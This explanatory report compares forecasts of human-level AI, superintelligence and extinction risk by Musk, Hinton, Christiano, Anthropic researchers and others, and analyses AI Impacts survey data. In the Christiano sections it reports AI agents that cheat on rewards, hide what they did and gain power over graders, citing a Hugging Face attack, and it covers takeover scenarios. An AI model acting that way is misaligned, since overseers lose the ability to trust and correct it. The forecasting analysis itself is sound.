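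By Musk's forecasts, the first milestone has hardly come any closer. It was at most 21 months away in March 2024 and at most 16 months away in August 2026. His date for the second moved from 2029 to 2030 or 2031, a delay of one or two years over almost two and a half, so it is nearer than it was. That delay is small compared with the uncertainty in most AI forecasts. Musk's record is a good reason to expect his dates to be too early, but we can't infer from it whether they are off by two years or twenty.

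On 22 November 2026, Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed people to the singularity. He was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century mathematics problem. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI system. Musk didn't say which model he considered superintelligent and offered no further evidence in the post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*.

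The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Eight days after his announcement, Musk wrote that superintelligence and robots "will vastly outperform humans in all fields of human activity", so he was describing at least part of the achievement as still to come.

### What "smarter than any human" would have to mean

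Musk and LeCun could agree on everything AI can do and still disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be extraordinary, but it would be a result in one field, achieved with a human mathematician. Chess programs have been better than every human at chess for decades, and no one calls them smarter than people. Excelling in one field falls far short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

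The strength of LeCun's examples as objections depends on whether Musk's prediction covers physical skills. In Riyadh, Musk spoke of AI doing anything a human can do, which would include driving and plumbing. He told Cruz that AI would do anything better than a human "cognitively", then added "Probably almost". LeCun's point about cars is a strong objection to the Riyadh claim but a weak one to what Musk told Cruz.

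To make the prediction testable, Musk would have to say which tasks count, which people the AI has to beat and whether one system must do everything. He might predict that by the end of 2027 a single system will beat the best human specialist at each of 100 intellectual tasks chosen in advance. Independent judges would compare the work without knowing who or what produced it. Some of the tasks would have to take months, because someone who is quick at puzzles may still be unable to run a research project.

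"Smarter than all humans combined" is even harder to interpret. It could mean that AI is as good as the best person at every task, but that is almost the same as the first milestone and shouldn't need another five years. It could also mean that AI systems achieve more than all of humanity working together, such as by making more scientific discoveries in a year than all human researchers. Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026), a Hungarian report on the *Economist* interview, describes this intelligence as including knowledge, behaviour and culture, which would make the comparison even harder to make.

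### His stake, and why he builds AI anyway

Musk is forecasting the progress of an industry in which he owns a company, xAI (now SpaceXAI), which develops the Grok models. When he made his predictions in Riyadh, xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion (Fortune, 2024). Investors who believe that AI will overtake all of humanity within five years have an obvious reason to buy shares in a company that develops it.

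He may still be sincere. He was warning about AI in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. Click.ro's *Elon Musk face o predicție uluitoare despre inteligența artificială* ("Elon Musk makes a stunning prediction about artificial intelligence") reports that he also told Cursor's staff that Grok was far behind its competitors and that Anthropic was clearly in the lead. He would be unlikely to say that if he only wanted to promote his own company. His financial interest is a better reason to doubt his early dates for AI capability than to doubt his concern.

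Musk has made a similar accusation against his rivals. At the All-In Summit he ridiculed people at OpenAI and Anthropic for saying there was a 10% chance of destroying humanity and then asking investors how many shares they wanted, according to 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) ("Musk says AI giants contradict themselves"). He had given a figure at least as high in Riyadh while his own company was seeking investors.

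Musk argues for building AI despite the risk, starting from the belief that no one can stop it. He told the *Economist* that he saw no way to halt the momentum of AI and robots, and that halting it might be wrong even if it were possible, because people would lose the benefits. He also thinks people won't be able to control AI once it is much more intelligent than they are, so what matters is the values the systems have and who builds them. He told the Cursor staff it was important for SpaceXAI to beat its rivals to developing technology that could do the controlling automatically. He has said he fears the race but would "rather be a participant than a bystander".

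The weak point in this argument is its first step, that the race can't be stopped. If every company joins because the others won't stop, their own decisions create much of the momentum they describe as unstoppable. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, told the *Baltimore Sun* that AI leaders sound like people who expect the race to happen anyway and think they can do slightly better than the next person. He thinks the world could still decide to stop. Musk's argument also depends on his company having some influence over the result, which is doubtful if Grok is as far behind as he says.

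To reduce the risk, Musk has proposed that competing companies test each other's most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). These tests might work better than a company's own because competitors have a strong incentive to raise the alarm about a dangerous model. They would also give companies that are behind an early look at the leaders' products.

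### How two names became attached to one year

Kurzweil and Musk do not appear to have made a joint forecast about 2030. The claim that they did seems to come from separate statements with similar dates. In 2016, eight years before Musk published his two milestones, Engadget listed both men as predicting conscious machines by 2030.

In 2020 The Independent called Musk's five-year prediction a significant revision of Kurzweil's prediction of 2045. The two predictions were about different events, but the article's subheading included the phrase "existential threat", so a reader could easily conclude that both men were predicting when AI would become one.

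An exchange in March 2024 again linked Kurzweil and Musk, this time to the same year. They were still predicting different events, but a headline could describe either prediction as "by 2029" or "by 2030". A year later, Musk told Ted Cruz there was a chance that AI would annihilate humanity, in a window that began in 2030. Someone who remembered all three statements could combine Kurzweil's reputation as a forecaster, Musk's date for superhuman AI and Musk's odds of disaster into one prediction that neither man had made.

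*马斯克当年的预测* ("Musk's prediction back then"), an article published by the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网) in September 2026, says in its headline that AI may surpass human intelligence in 2030 and may "in the future" end humanity. The summary underneath omits "in the future", so 2030 seems to apply to both predictions. Neither the headline nor the summary mentions Kurzweil, but the article's keywords include his name and Singularity University, which he founded with Diamandis.

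## What dates do other leading figures in AI give?

Most of the famous dates from other leading figures in AI are also for when AI will reach certain capabilities, but a few people have given both a probability and a deadline for a catastrophe. Of the estimates below, the highest for the years before 2030 comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who in September 2026 gave a 15% chance of irreversibly losing control of AI within three years. Geoffrey Hinton and Evan Hubinger speak of a chance of about 10% or more, but over ten years.

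| Forecaster and position | Date | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | January 2025 | Human-level AI | 2028 | 50% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| Andrej Karpathy, co-founder of OpenAI | October 2025 | AGI | About 2035 | Not given |
| Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution | June 2026 | Superintelligence | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | Not given |
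| Jacob Coxon, former Anthropic researcher | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | Not given |
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | 2036 | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | About 2036 | About 10% |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | September 2027; September 2029 | 4%; 15% |
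| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | November 2027 | "More like" 10% than 1% |

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, won a Nobel Prize in Physics for research that underlies today's AI. He used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In 2023, the year he left Google, he shortened his estimate to 20 years or less. In September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it might take ten years or less.

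The headline of Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) ("Perhaps in 10 years or less") connects those ten years to human extinction. But Hinton's May 2023 remarks in ControlAI's collection show that his 30 to 50 years was originally an estimate of when machines would become smarter than people. The shorter figure is most naturally read as a revision of that estimate.

In the *Newsnight* interview, presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked him whether he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that it would be very foolish to assume 1%, but that nobody really knew how to make a sensible estimate. Derbyshire had supplied both the percentage and the decade, so his answer is weaker evidence of his own view than an unprompted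 forecast.

Hinton's other figures are hard to combine into one forecast. In June 2024 he said he thought the existential risk was above 50%, but that he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. In December 2024 he gave a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) ("The 'godfather' of AI warns of a risk"). His public figure therefore seems to reflect other people's opinions as well as his own. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess".

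When Hinton told Congress that about a year was left to act, he was giving lawmakers a deadline, not predicting the date of a catastrophe. A government might have only a year to pass effective rules even if the disaster those rules were meant to prevent was ten years away.

In November 2026 he began repeating a much shorter timescale. He said he had been scaring people by telling them that AI might become smarter than them within ten years, but that Christiano's lectures suggested "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying*, 2026). He planned to tell European Union leaders the same that week. "This stuff" seems to mean AI becoming smarter than people, but La Nouvelle Tribune presents the remark as a warning of an AI takeover. Christiano thinks either could happen within 18 months, but doesn't think a takeover that soon is likely.

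### The warnings from Anthropic staff

Coxon's claim that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" is mainly about what his former colleagues believe. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so he was well placed to hear their opinions. But he gave no probability, and outsiders can't check private conversations.

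Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this at over 10% within the next decade, or by 2036, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. He therefore agreed with Coxon about the danger but gave no figure for the end of this decade, the date that made headlines. If his 10% were spread evenly over the ten years, about 4% would fall before the end of 2030.

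The risk is probably not spread evenly over time, however. Hubinger thinks existing models pose little risk. He worries about superintelligence that emerges through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. If so, the risk would stay low until such systems existed and then rise sharply, so his estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030 depends mostly on how soon he expects them.

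Coxon agrees that existing models carry no risk of extinction, telling CNN that they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. But he told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027, and he told *WIRED* that people at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". He may mean that the decisive mistakes could happen in those years and the deaths later.

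Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, also supported Coxon in a post written in a personal capacity. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reproduces the beginning of the post, in which he says AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He added that more senior employees were more concerned. This may be because they know more about unreleased systems. It may also be partly because they chose to join Anthropic already believing that AI would be extremely powerful and dangerous.

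Hubinger's reasons for his 10% estimate were that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and had found that AI was speeding up AI research faster than the company expected. Both are good reasons to be worried, but neither is a basis for choosing 10% over 3% or 40%. He published no calculation, so his figure is best read as an informed impression.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given percentages without deadlines. In October 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, and in September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Neither description is limited to extinction, and both might cover a disaster from which civilization recovered. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry,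 but that claim doesn't give a date for a catastrophe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book on superhuman AI with Nate Soares, is far more certain. He thinks everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. This puts the risk in that case close to 100%, but he gives no date for it.

### Paul Christiano's 15%

Christiano helped to develop the training method behind today's chatbots, in which people rate a system's answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

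Christiano thinks most people could die after such a loss of control. His three-year period ends in September 2029, so his estimate for the end of 2030 must be at least 15%. That is several times the 2% to 3% that Musk's answer to Ted Cruz implies.

Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported Christiano's statement as support for Coxon. Christiano and Coxon described overlapping dangers, but Christiano's percentages are for losing control and would be lower for extinction alone.

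His argument begins with companies automating AI research, which he thinks could take from several months to several years. He notes that OpenAI has predicted it might be possible within 18 months. He argues that full automation might then set off an intelligence explosion, despite shortages of computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In that case, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the almost ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence.

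The argument also depends on what goals such systems would have. Companies train AI agents by rewarding them for high scores. An agent might learn to get those scores by cheating, hiding what it has done and gaining power over the people who grade it. Christiano considers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face evidence that this danger is no longer just theoretical. He expects people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence with such habits.

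Christiano gives much more reasoning for his percentage than Musk or Hinton has given for theirs. But he doesn't give a probability for each step, so a critic who thinks full automation is half as likely as he does can't work out how much to lower his 15% estimate. He writes that the numbers reflect his subjective beliefs and don't come from a model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

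He sounded more alarmed two months later. In three Toronto lectures, which appear in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

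Christiano also said that if companies built AI the fastest and easiest way they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to do that. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures, mentions this condition at first but later writes about driving the risk "down from 50%", as if that were Christiano's overall estimate.

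The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano for a one-year figure in *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published on 16 November. Christiano said the risk was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. This isn't necessarily an increase on his September figure of 4%. That figure was already closer to 10% than to 1% in relative terms, since 4% is four times 1% but 10% is only two and a half times 4%.

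He told Patel there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If half of those cases ended in a takeover, the risk would be about 17% in the first year, which is consistent with his "significantly more than 10%".

### What changed between September and November

By November, Christiano had two new kinds of evidence, one of which was the performance of AI systems in mathematics and computer science. In his second lecture, he argued that AI had produced more mathematical progress in October 2026 than the field had made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He admits that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power. A computer can often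 check a formal proof quickly, but testing an idea for training a better model may take weeks on expensive chips.

The other was data from Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems. Christiano said the data were consistent with AI progress having roughly doubled in speed over the previous 6 to 12 months. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) ("An OpenAI board member warned of a high risk") reports that three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results. Outsiders therefore have to trust them on an important part of the evidence.

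Christiano also mentioned a test by the Center for AI Safety, a research group, that uses jobs that take freelancers about ten hours. The share of these jobs that AI systems completed acceptably rose from under 2% to about 40% in a year. Over two months, he raised his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from one-half to about two-thirds, though he described the data as low-confidence.

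The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), was less surprised by the METR findings, because they matched the public trends and what company staff had been saying. He also noticed that, apart from the timing of the danger, Christiano's account closely resembles one Christiano might have given in 2016. Christiano says his most obvious mistake has been to underestimate how fast AI would progress.

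Mowshowitz is worried about AI, but he says many people will doubt that an incident like the Hugging Face attack could grow into something humanity can't recover from. An AI that had taken over its own grading might get its reward and not try to control anything else. People might also notice the problem before it became irreversible. Christiano's odds depend heavily on how likely these outcomes are.

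### Forecasts of AGI and superintelligence

Legg has long expected human-level AI around 2028. In January 2025, he said that prediction still seemed about right and now meant a 50% chance of AGI in the next three years. His company is trying to build AGI, so he knows the research unusually well but also has a commercial reason to be optimistic about it.

When asked in 2011 how likely AI was to cause human extinction, Legg distinguished between extinction within a year of human-level AI and extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he said he didn't know, "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Multiplying this range by his 50% chance of AGI by 2028 gives a 2.5% to 25% chance that AGI arrives by then and causes extinction within a year. He gave the two estimates 14 years apart and does not appear to have combined them himself. The range is so wide that we can infer little about the risk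 of extinction from even a confident date for AGI.

Irving, a safety researcher who co-founded the research organization Resolution, said in a June 2026 interview that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. He added that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that he had seen no compelling evidence that the plans would keep working as AI moves from human level to superintelligence (Reed 2026, a summary of the interview). He and Christiano expect similar technology at similar times, so much of the remaining uncertainty is about whether those plans will work.

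### Why LeCun, Marcus and Karpathy expect it later

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that large language models can reach human-level intelligence at all. They learn mostly by predicting text, and he argues that this doesn't give them the understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and ability to plan that people and animals have. He now runs a company developing a different kind of AI, so he too has a financial interest in his forecast.

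In 2024, LeCun wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, which is sooner than his reputation suggests. He disagrees with Hinton more about danger than about dates. He thinks intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate and that engineers can build in suitable goals and limits. In November 2026, he still held that AI lacked basic human abilities, and he answered Musk's claim of superintelligence with the example of learning to drive.

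Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that language models make things up and fail in situations unlike those in their training data. He thinks reliable AI will need to combine them with older methods that follow explicit rules. In 2022 he offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029, but Musk did not accept. Marcus proposed five tests, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing long programs without errors, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. AI has since become much better at the last two, but the kitchen test also requires a capable robot.

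Karpathy, who used to lead AI at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said AI agents couldn't remember what people taught them or use a computer reliably. He had also learned from working on self-driving cars that a good demonstration comes early, and that each further step in reliability, from 90% to 99% and then from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much effort as the last. He said this before the 2026 models, which are much better at long tasks on a computer.

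Karpathy and Hinton give almost the same date for human-level or smarter AI, although journalists tend to place Karpathy among the sceptics and Hinton among the alarmed. Karpathy's decade from October 2025 ends in 2035, and Hinton's ten years from September 2026 end in 2036.

### Are the warnings a form of marketing?

Some critics suspect that these warnings benefit the people who make them. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may appeal to investors. Infobae cites the website Gizmodo's point that urgency helps some AI safety organizations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation.

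Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He said that, if anything, executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in public. He had just resigned, and he suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would hurt both of his former employers. Hubinger still works for Anthropic, but telling the public that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence would be unlikely to work as advertising.

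A sincere warning can still be useful to a company. Coxon himself describes people at Anthropic who think they must win the race because nobody else will act responsibly. That belief gives them a reason to keep building the technology they fear, and the reason gets stronger as the technology seems more frightening.

Christiano's position could bias his public estimate in either direction. The OpenAI Foundation put him on the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. He also advises the US government on AI, but recuses himself in that role from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He says he owns no OpenAI equity. Some readers of his statement worried that he would now say too little. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, took the appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about AI companies, and another thought he had softened his tone because he was a director. If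 they are right, his private estimate could be higher than 15%.

Jensen Huang, the co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that Hinton's 10% was "not grounded on science". Critics including LeCun call such percentages gut feelings. Huang has a commercial interest, since AI companies train their models on Nvidia's chips, but his objection is largely correct, and Hinton has said much the same about his own figures.

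In an interview with *The Guardian*, which the Chinese site DoNews reported in October, Hinton answered that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted people to understand that something extremely serious might happen. He said you wouldn't get into a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

The comparison explains why a rough figure can matter, since few people would get into the car at 3% either. But an engineer could test the car or look up how often that model has crashed, and nobody can do either for superintelligence. Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that some security experts prefer to start from what AI systems have already done, and argue that the incidents on record justify tighter oversight but not panic. Companies could follow that advice without agreeing on the odds of extinction, though it might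 not be enough if Christiano is right about how quickly the systems will improve.

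## What do surveys of AI researchers find?

AI researchers who answer large surveys expect human-level AI later than Hinton, Legg or Karpathy do. In the latest results of the main survey series, the combined forecast is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2042. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI will end or permanently disempower humanity is 10%, but the question has no deadline, so this isn't an estimate of the risk by 2030.

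AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. The group collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The survey's two measures of human-level AI are high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is about tasks, and full automation of labour (FAOL), which is about occupations.

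| Answers collected | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | Over 60 years after HLMI | Not asked |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

In 2016 the forecast put HLMI 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 it was 18 years away. The passage of time accounts for eight years of that 27-year difference. Most of the rest came between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast date moved 13 years earlier, after moving only one year in the previous six. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those two rounds. AI Impacts also widened the survey in 2023, from two conferences to six publication venues, but this probably doesn't explain the change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers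 who had published at the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample.

### Who takes part and what they are asked

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published in 2023 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding people it had invited by mistake. The 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 responses and a rate of 15%.

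The survey counts HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They are also told to consider whether machines could do the work, whether or not anyone has adopted them, so a researcher who expects companies to take 20 years to replace their staff should leave those years out of their estimate.

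Respondents also had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who thought a world war likely in the 2030s would have to ignore the delay it might cause. The 2042 date is therefore probably somewhat earlier than the one they would give without that assumption.

### How the answers become one date

Half of the respondents name the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half give the chance that it arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers to estimate their probability of HLMI by any given year. It then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

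With this kind of averaging, a minority who expect HLMI soon can greatly raise the estimates for early years. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2030 at 1%, 5% and 48%. The average is 18%, though two of the three put the chance at 5% or less. The real answers are skewed in the same direction. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that among people whom the 2023 survey asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years, the average answer was 18% and the median was 10%.

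Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data, also found that the fitted curves sometimes misrepresent people's answers. Each curve is a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers and so can't always pass through a respondent's three points. For example, one person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using a more flexible curve hardly changes the combined forecast. Using the median of everyone's probabilities instead of the average can change it a lot, and Adamczewski is unsure which is better.

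### The chance of HLMI by 2030

The combined 2023 forecast gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2031. A straight line between those points gives a chance of about 17.5% by 2030.

The 2024 answers probably imply a slightly higher figure, but the whole curve may not have moved by the same five years as the headline date. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved by 13 years but the 10% date by only two, from 2029 to 2027.

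The researchers as a group therefore consider HLMI by 2030 unlikely, but not so unlikely that a government could ignore it. They are very unsure about later dates, and the 2023 forecast does not reach an 80% chance of HLMI until 2110.

HLMI is a much stricter standard than Kurzweil's Turing test, and is closer to Musk's first milestone, AI smarter than any human.

### Why automating every job takes 56 years longer

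The survey defines FAOL as the point when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. In the 2024 round, the forecast date for FAOL is 56 years after the one for HLMI, and in 2022 the gap was 104 years. The two dates ought to be close, since occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

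AI Impacts does not know why. Different people answer the two questions, and those who get the FAOL question are first asked to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. In 2023 they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics. Thinking about a particular difficult job may make them more cautious. The FAOL question also lacks the condition about disruption to science, and some people may read it as asking when companies will actually replace their workers, despite the instruction not to.

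The effect is just as visible in the near term. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of FAOL within ten years was 0% and the average was 6%. For HLMI, the median was 10% and the average was 18%.

Adamczewski found that the press has reported the HLMI date far more widely than the FAOL date. He prefers to combine the two, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and a 50% chance by 2073. By that estimate, the chance for 2030 would be much lower than 17%. But the 2073 date is also partly due to his using the median instead of the average.

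HLMI is probably the more useful measure for judging when AI might become dangerous, because an AI could threaten people before it could replace every surgeon and electrician. Still, researchers' answers shift by half a century when the question asks about "occupations" instead of "tasks". This suggests that they don't have firm beliefs about when machines will outperform people, which is a reason to distrust the exact year.

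### Asking for a year or for a probability

A smaller change in wording also has a large effect. In 2023, respondents asked to name years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for set dates put it at 2057, 34 years away. AI Impacts does not know which version is more accurate, so it weights them equally, and the published date of 2047 lies between them.

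The individual answers show the same pattern. The median person in the first group gave a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median person in the second group, asked about the same period, gave 30%. One possible explanation is that doubt about whether the event will ever happen is easier to express by giving a low probability than by naming a year.

Two surveys of the same researchers, each using a different version, could have reported dates 17 years apart with no change in the technology. That gap is more than three times the five-year shift between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, which Portfolio presents as HLMI coming closer. But AI Impacts asks the questions the same way each time, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than any single date.

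### The question about extinction

In the general version of the survey's question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2024 round, the average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%.

The survey has two other versions, and each person sees only one of the three. The published 2023 results show how they compare.

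| What the 2023 question asked about | People | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same outcome from human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| The same outcome from future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second answer should not be higher than the first. It may be higher because the wording reminds people of a specific danger they had overlooked or underrated.

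Only the third version has a deadline, 2123. Adding it lowered the average by less than two percentage points. Either the researchers think nearly all the danger will come within the next century, or they give much the same figure whatever period they are asked about, as Musk seems to do.

When the answers to all three 2024 versions of the question are pooled, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers disagree more than these figures may suggest. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compared AI systems' answers to the general question with those researchers gave in 2023. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

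It's also unclear how much of the probability is for outcomes in which people die. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in *FAQ* (2025) that AI researchers often seem more concerned about other outcomes, and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead. That matters less for this question, since permanent disempowerment would also be an existential catastrophe.

A researcher can give a 10% chance of such a catastrophe and still worry more about something else. In the 2024 round, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words.

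### What the answers imply for 2030

AI Impacts did not ask for the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2030, but spreading the 14.4% from its 2023 results evenly over the next hundred years gives roughly 1% by the end of 2030.

As with Hubinger's estimate, though, the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly. Another approach starts with the 17% or 18% chance of HLMI by 2030. In the 2023 question behind the 38% figure, which assumes that HLMI will exist, respondents gave "extremely bad" long-run outcomes an average probability of 9%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 1.6% that HLMI arrives by 2030 and eventually leads to such an outcome. Using the higher averages from the extinction question instead gives about 3%.

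Only part of that would fall before 2031. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, which suggests that most don't expect very rapid change. But the researchers who expect HLMI soonest may also be the most worried about it, in which case multiplying averages would understate the risk. AI might also cause a catastrophe before HLMI. A risk of around 1% by 2030 would fit the survey, but that estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance of losing control by September 2029 is far higher.

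One survey did cover the years 2025 to 2030. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They thought that if the world carries on as usual, 18 of the risks each have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome in that period. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and a few large cyberattacks might cause losses that large. The result suggests that experts expect serious harm soon, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they expect an existential catastrophe.

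### Other groups, other dates

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an earlier survey in 2012 and 2013, which they describe in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They asked four groups, including people at a conference on AGI and a list of the most cited AI researchers, when they expected human-level AI, defined as machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The overall medians were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The latest AI Impacts round has a similar 50% date, 2042, but for a much harder achievement, which suggests that researchers now expect faster progress than they did 12 years earlier.

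People who work on AI safety expect it sooner. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field answered a survey connected with an event about existential risk. Their median year for AGI was 2033, and their median estimate of existential risk from AI before 2100 was 25%. The AI Impacts date is nine years later, perhaps partly because it is for HLMI, which is stricter than most definitions of AGI.

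The 25% estimate is harder to compare because it comes from people who work on reducing the risk. They have thought about the question much more than most AI researchers have, but people who consider the risk negligible rarely choose that work. Even this estimate extends to 2100, 70 years after 2030.

### Do the people who answer differ from those who don't?

Nine out of ten people AI Impacts contacted for the latest round did not take part. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, in which case the respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole.

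In her published replies, which are about the 2023 round, Grace argues that its 15% response rate was normal for a survey of that size, and that the survey of more than 4,000 researchers had a rate of 4%. A normal rate can still produce a biased sample, so her evidence about who responded is more important. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. AI Impacts offered people $50, which attracts some who have no strong opinion. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished, so few can have quit out of annoyance at the questions about extinction.

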